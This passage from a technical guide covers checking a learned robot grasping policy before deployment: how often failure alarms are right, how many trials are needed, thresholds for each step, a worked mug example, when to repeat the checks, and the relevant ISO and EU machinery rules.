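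The tester can check whether a failure monitor detects secure grasps by scoring it on the matched frames. If it ranks them no better than chance, it isn't detecting grasp security, even if it predicts failure well. A team that only wants an alarm may not need activations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proposes checking whether the policy's planned actions are consistent, while using a vision-language model to assess task progress from video.

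### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the mug slips in 5% of grasps, and a signal detects 90% of the slips but raises a false alarm in 10% of the good grasps. In 1,000 grasps, the signal detects 45 of the 50 slips and raises 95 false alarms in the 950 good grasps. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α],

where π is the share of grasps that slip, β the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate. With the same signal, the share depends heavily on how common slips are:

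| Grasps that slip | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 25% | 75% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The share of alarms that are correct would be much higher on the mug recording, with its 25% failure rate, than a team could expect in ordinary use.

The false-alarm rate in the formula applies to whole grasps, so using a per-frame rate would be misleading. If the monitor checks 100 frames per grasp and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each frame, it will interrupt about 9.5% of good grasps, assuming the errors are independent.

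A signal that is right 32% of the time can still be useful. If the robot responds to each alarm by setting the mug down and grasping it again, which takes three seconds, the 95 false alarms add less than five minutes per 1,000 grasps. If a person has to come over for each alarm, the signal may not be worth using.

Podolinsky and colleagues choose the alarm threshold so that both the false-alarm rate and the early detection rate meet set limits with 90% confidence. They then use the formula to calculate a lower bound on the share of correct alarms. If the data can't support the limits, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. In the remaining runs, both limits always held on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs. Before relying on such a guarantee, a team should therefore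 check that the calibration episodes resemble the robot's actual work.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 60 attempts, this chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%. A team that sees no failures in 60 attempts therefore has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.9% on the failure rate. To get the bound below 1%, the team would need 299 attempts without a failure.

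*Physical AI* uses a stricter, two-sided interval, which gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. After 60 successes in 60 trials, the same method gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

These bounds hold only for the conditions of the trials, so 60 lifts of dry mugs in one kitchen give no bound for wet mugs. The attempts also have to be independent, which is doubtful if the same few mugs appear repeatedly. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of attempts. If the 60 lifts involve only six mugs, the sample size for a claim about new mugs is six. Even if the robot drops none of the six, the upper bound on the share of new mugs it would drop is 39%.

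Success-rate estimates are less precise when the robot fails often. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that at a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way for ten trials and about 10 points for 100 trials.

A team can run fewer trials by using a sequential test, which lets it stop early without raising the chance of a wrong conclusion. *Physical AI* cites one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measures more informative than success or failure. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) instead combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a method of this kind saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulated and real results correlate closely, and none when they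 hardly correlate.

### Thresholds for each step

The team should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that hoped for 0.80 can easily find reasons to accept 0.78. The thresholds in this table are invented for the mug policy. A policy that handles heavier or more dangerous objects would need stricter ones.

| Step | Threshold | What to do if the result misses it |
|---|---|---|
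| Label audit | At least 80% of "secure" labels and 80% of "insecure" labels agree with the push test | Collect data: rewrite the labelling rules or replace captions with push-test labels |
| Held-out score | AUROC of at least 0.90, and higher than every simple baseline | Collect data: add attempts, and probe other layers and positions |
| Matched test | AUROC of at least 0.80 | Collect data: add matched holds and run extra physical trials on them; don't use the probe as a monitor |
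| Intervention | The predicted response in at least half the lifts, and at least three times as often as with any control edit | Test the policy on holds that really are loose; retrain if it keeps lifting |
| Physical trials | No drops in 60 lifts for each condition of use | Retrain, or restrict use to the conditions that passed |

If the policy meets all five thresholds, the team can deploy it under the conditions of the trials. A policy that misses one of the first four can still be deployed if it passes the physical trials, including the extra ones, but the team can't then claim that it recognizes a secure hold. If the robot keeps lifting whatever the tester does, the intervention is ambiguous and counts as a miss.

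After a miss, the team needs new test data for the next try. A policy that drops 5% of mugs has about a 5% chance of lifting 60 mugs without a drop. If the team repeated the test up to ten times and kept the first pass, that chance would rise to 38%. Good policies can also miss the threshold. One that drops only 1% of mugs would miss it 45% of the time. A team that expects a drop rate that low could plan a longer test that allows for a drop or two.

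### The decision for the mug policy

In the label audit, 85% of the "secure" labels were right but only 75% of the "insecure" ones were, so the captions miss the first threshold. The team replaces the captions for insecure holds with push-test labels and continues. The probe's held-out AUROC of 0.95 only narrowly meets the second threshold, because a baseline that used all the joint readings reached 0.94. The matched score of 0.68 clearly misses the third threshold.

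The intervention meets its threshold, producing the predicted response in 24 of 40 lifts, compared with 6 for the most effective control. Together with the matched score, this suggests that the policy acts on an estimate of grasp security that is often wrong when two holds look alike. The probe is too weak to use as an alarm, and the team has to run extra trials on holds that look alike but differ in security, such as holds on dry and wet mugs.

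Suppose the robot then drops none of 60 dry mugs and 9 of 60 wet ones. The team can approve the robot for dry mugs, with an upper bound of about 5% on the drop rate, if the trials included enough different mugs. This restriction works only if staff can keep wet mugs away from the robot. For wet mugs, the team can retrain the policy on demonstrations that include slips and new grasps. If the policy's inputs don't distinguish wet mugs from dry ones, the robot will need a touch or force sensor before retraining.

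### When to repeat the check

A concept check applies to one set of weights on one robot with a particular range of objects. Any change that affects the activations, or that affects which holds are secure, can make the result out of date.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The policy's activations change, and it may make new mistakes | All steps except labelling the old frames, whose labels remain valid; add attempts by the new policy |
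| New gripper | Friction and finger positions change, so the same pose may no longer give a secure hold | Everything, including the push tests |
| New camera or camera position | The policy receives different images | All steps on new images; in a simulator, the tester can render the saved states again and keep their labels |
| New set of objects | The probe and the policy may both fail on unfamiliar shapes or surfaces | The label audit, both probe scores, the intervention and the trials, all on the new objects |

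A monitor also needs a new alarm threshold after each of these changes. Retraining the probe is quick (Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card), so new recordings and trials are likely to take most of the time.

### Standards and law

An authority may not accept a concept check as evidence of safety. The contents list of ISO 10218-1:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, includes risk assessment, safety functions, and verification and validation, but has no heading for learned policies or internal representations. ISO says the standard doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Its recital on risk assessment covers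 foreseeable software updates and risks from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, but doesn't mention internal representations. Another recital calls for a new conformity assessment if an unplanned physical or digital change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protective measures. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that require third-party assessment. A manufacturer that wants a probe to stop the arm for safety reasons should therefore ask early whether the probe falls into this category.
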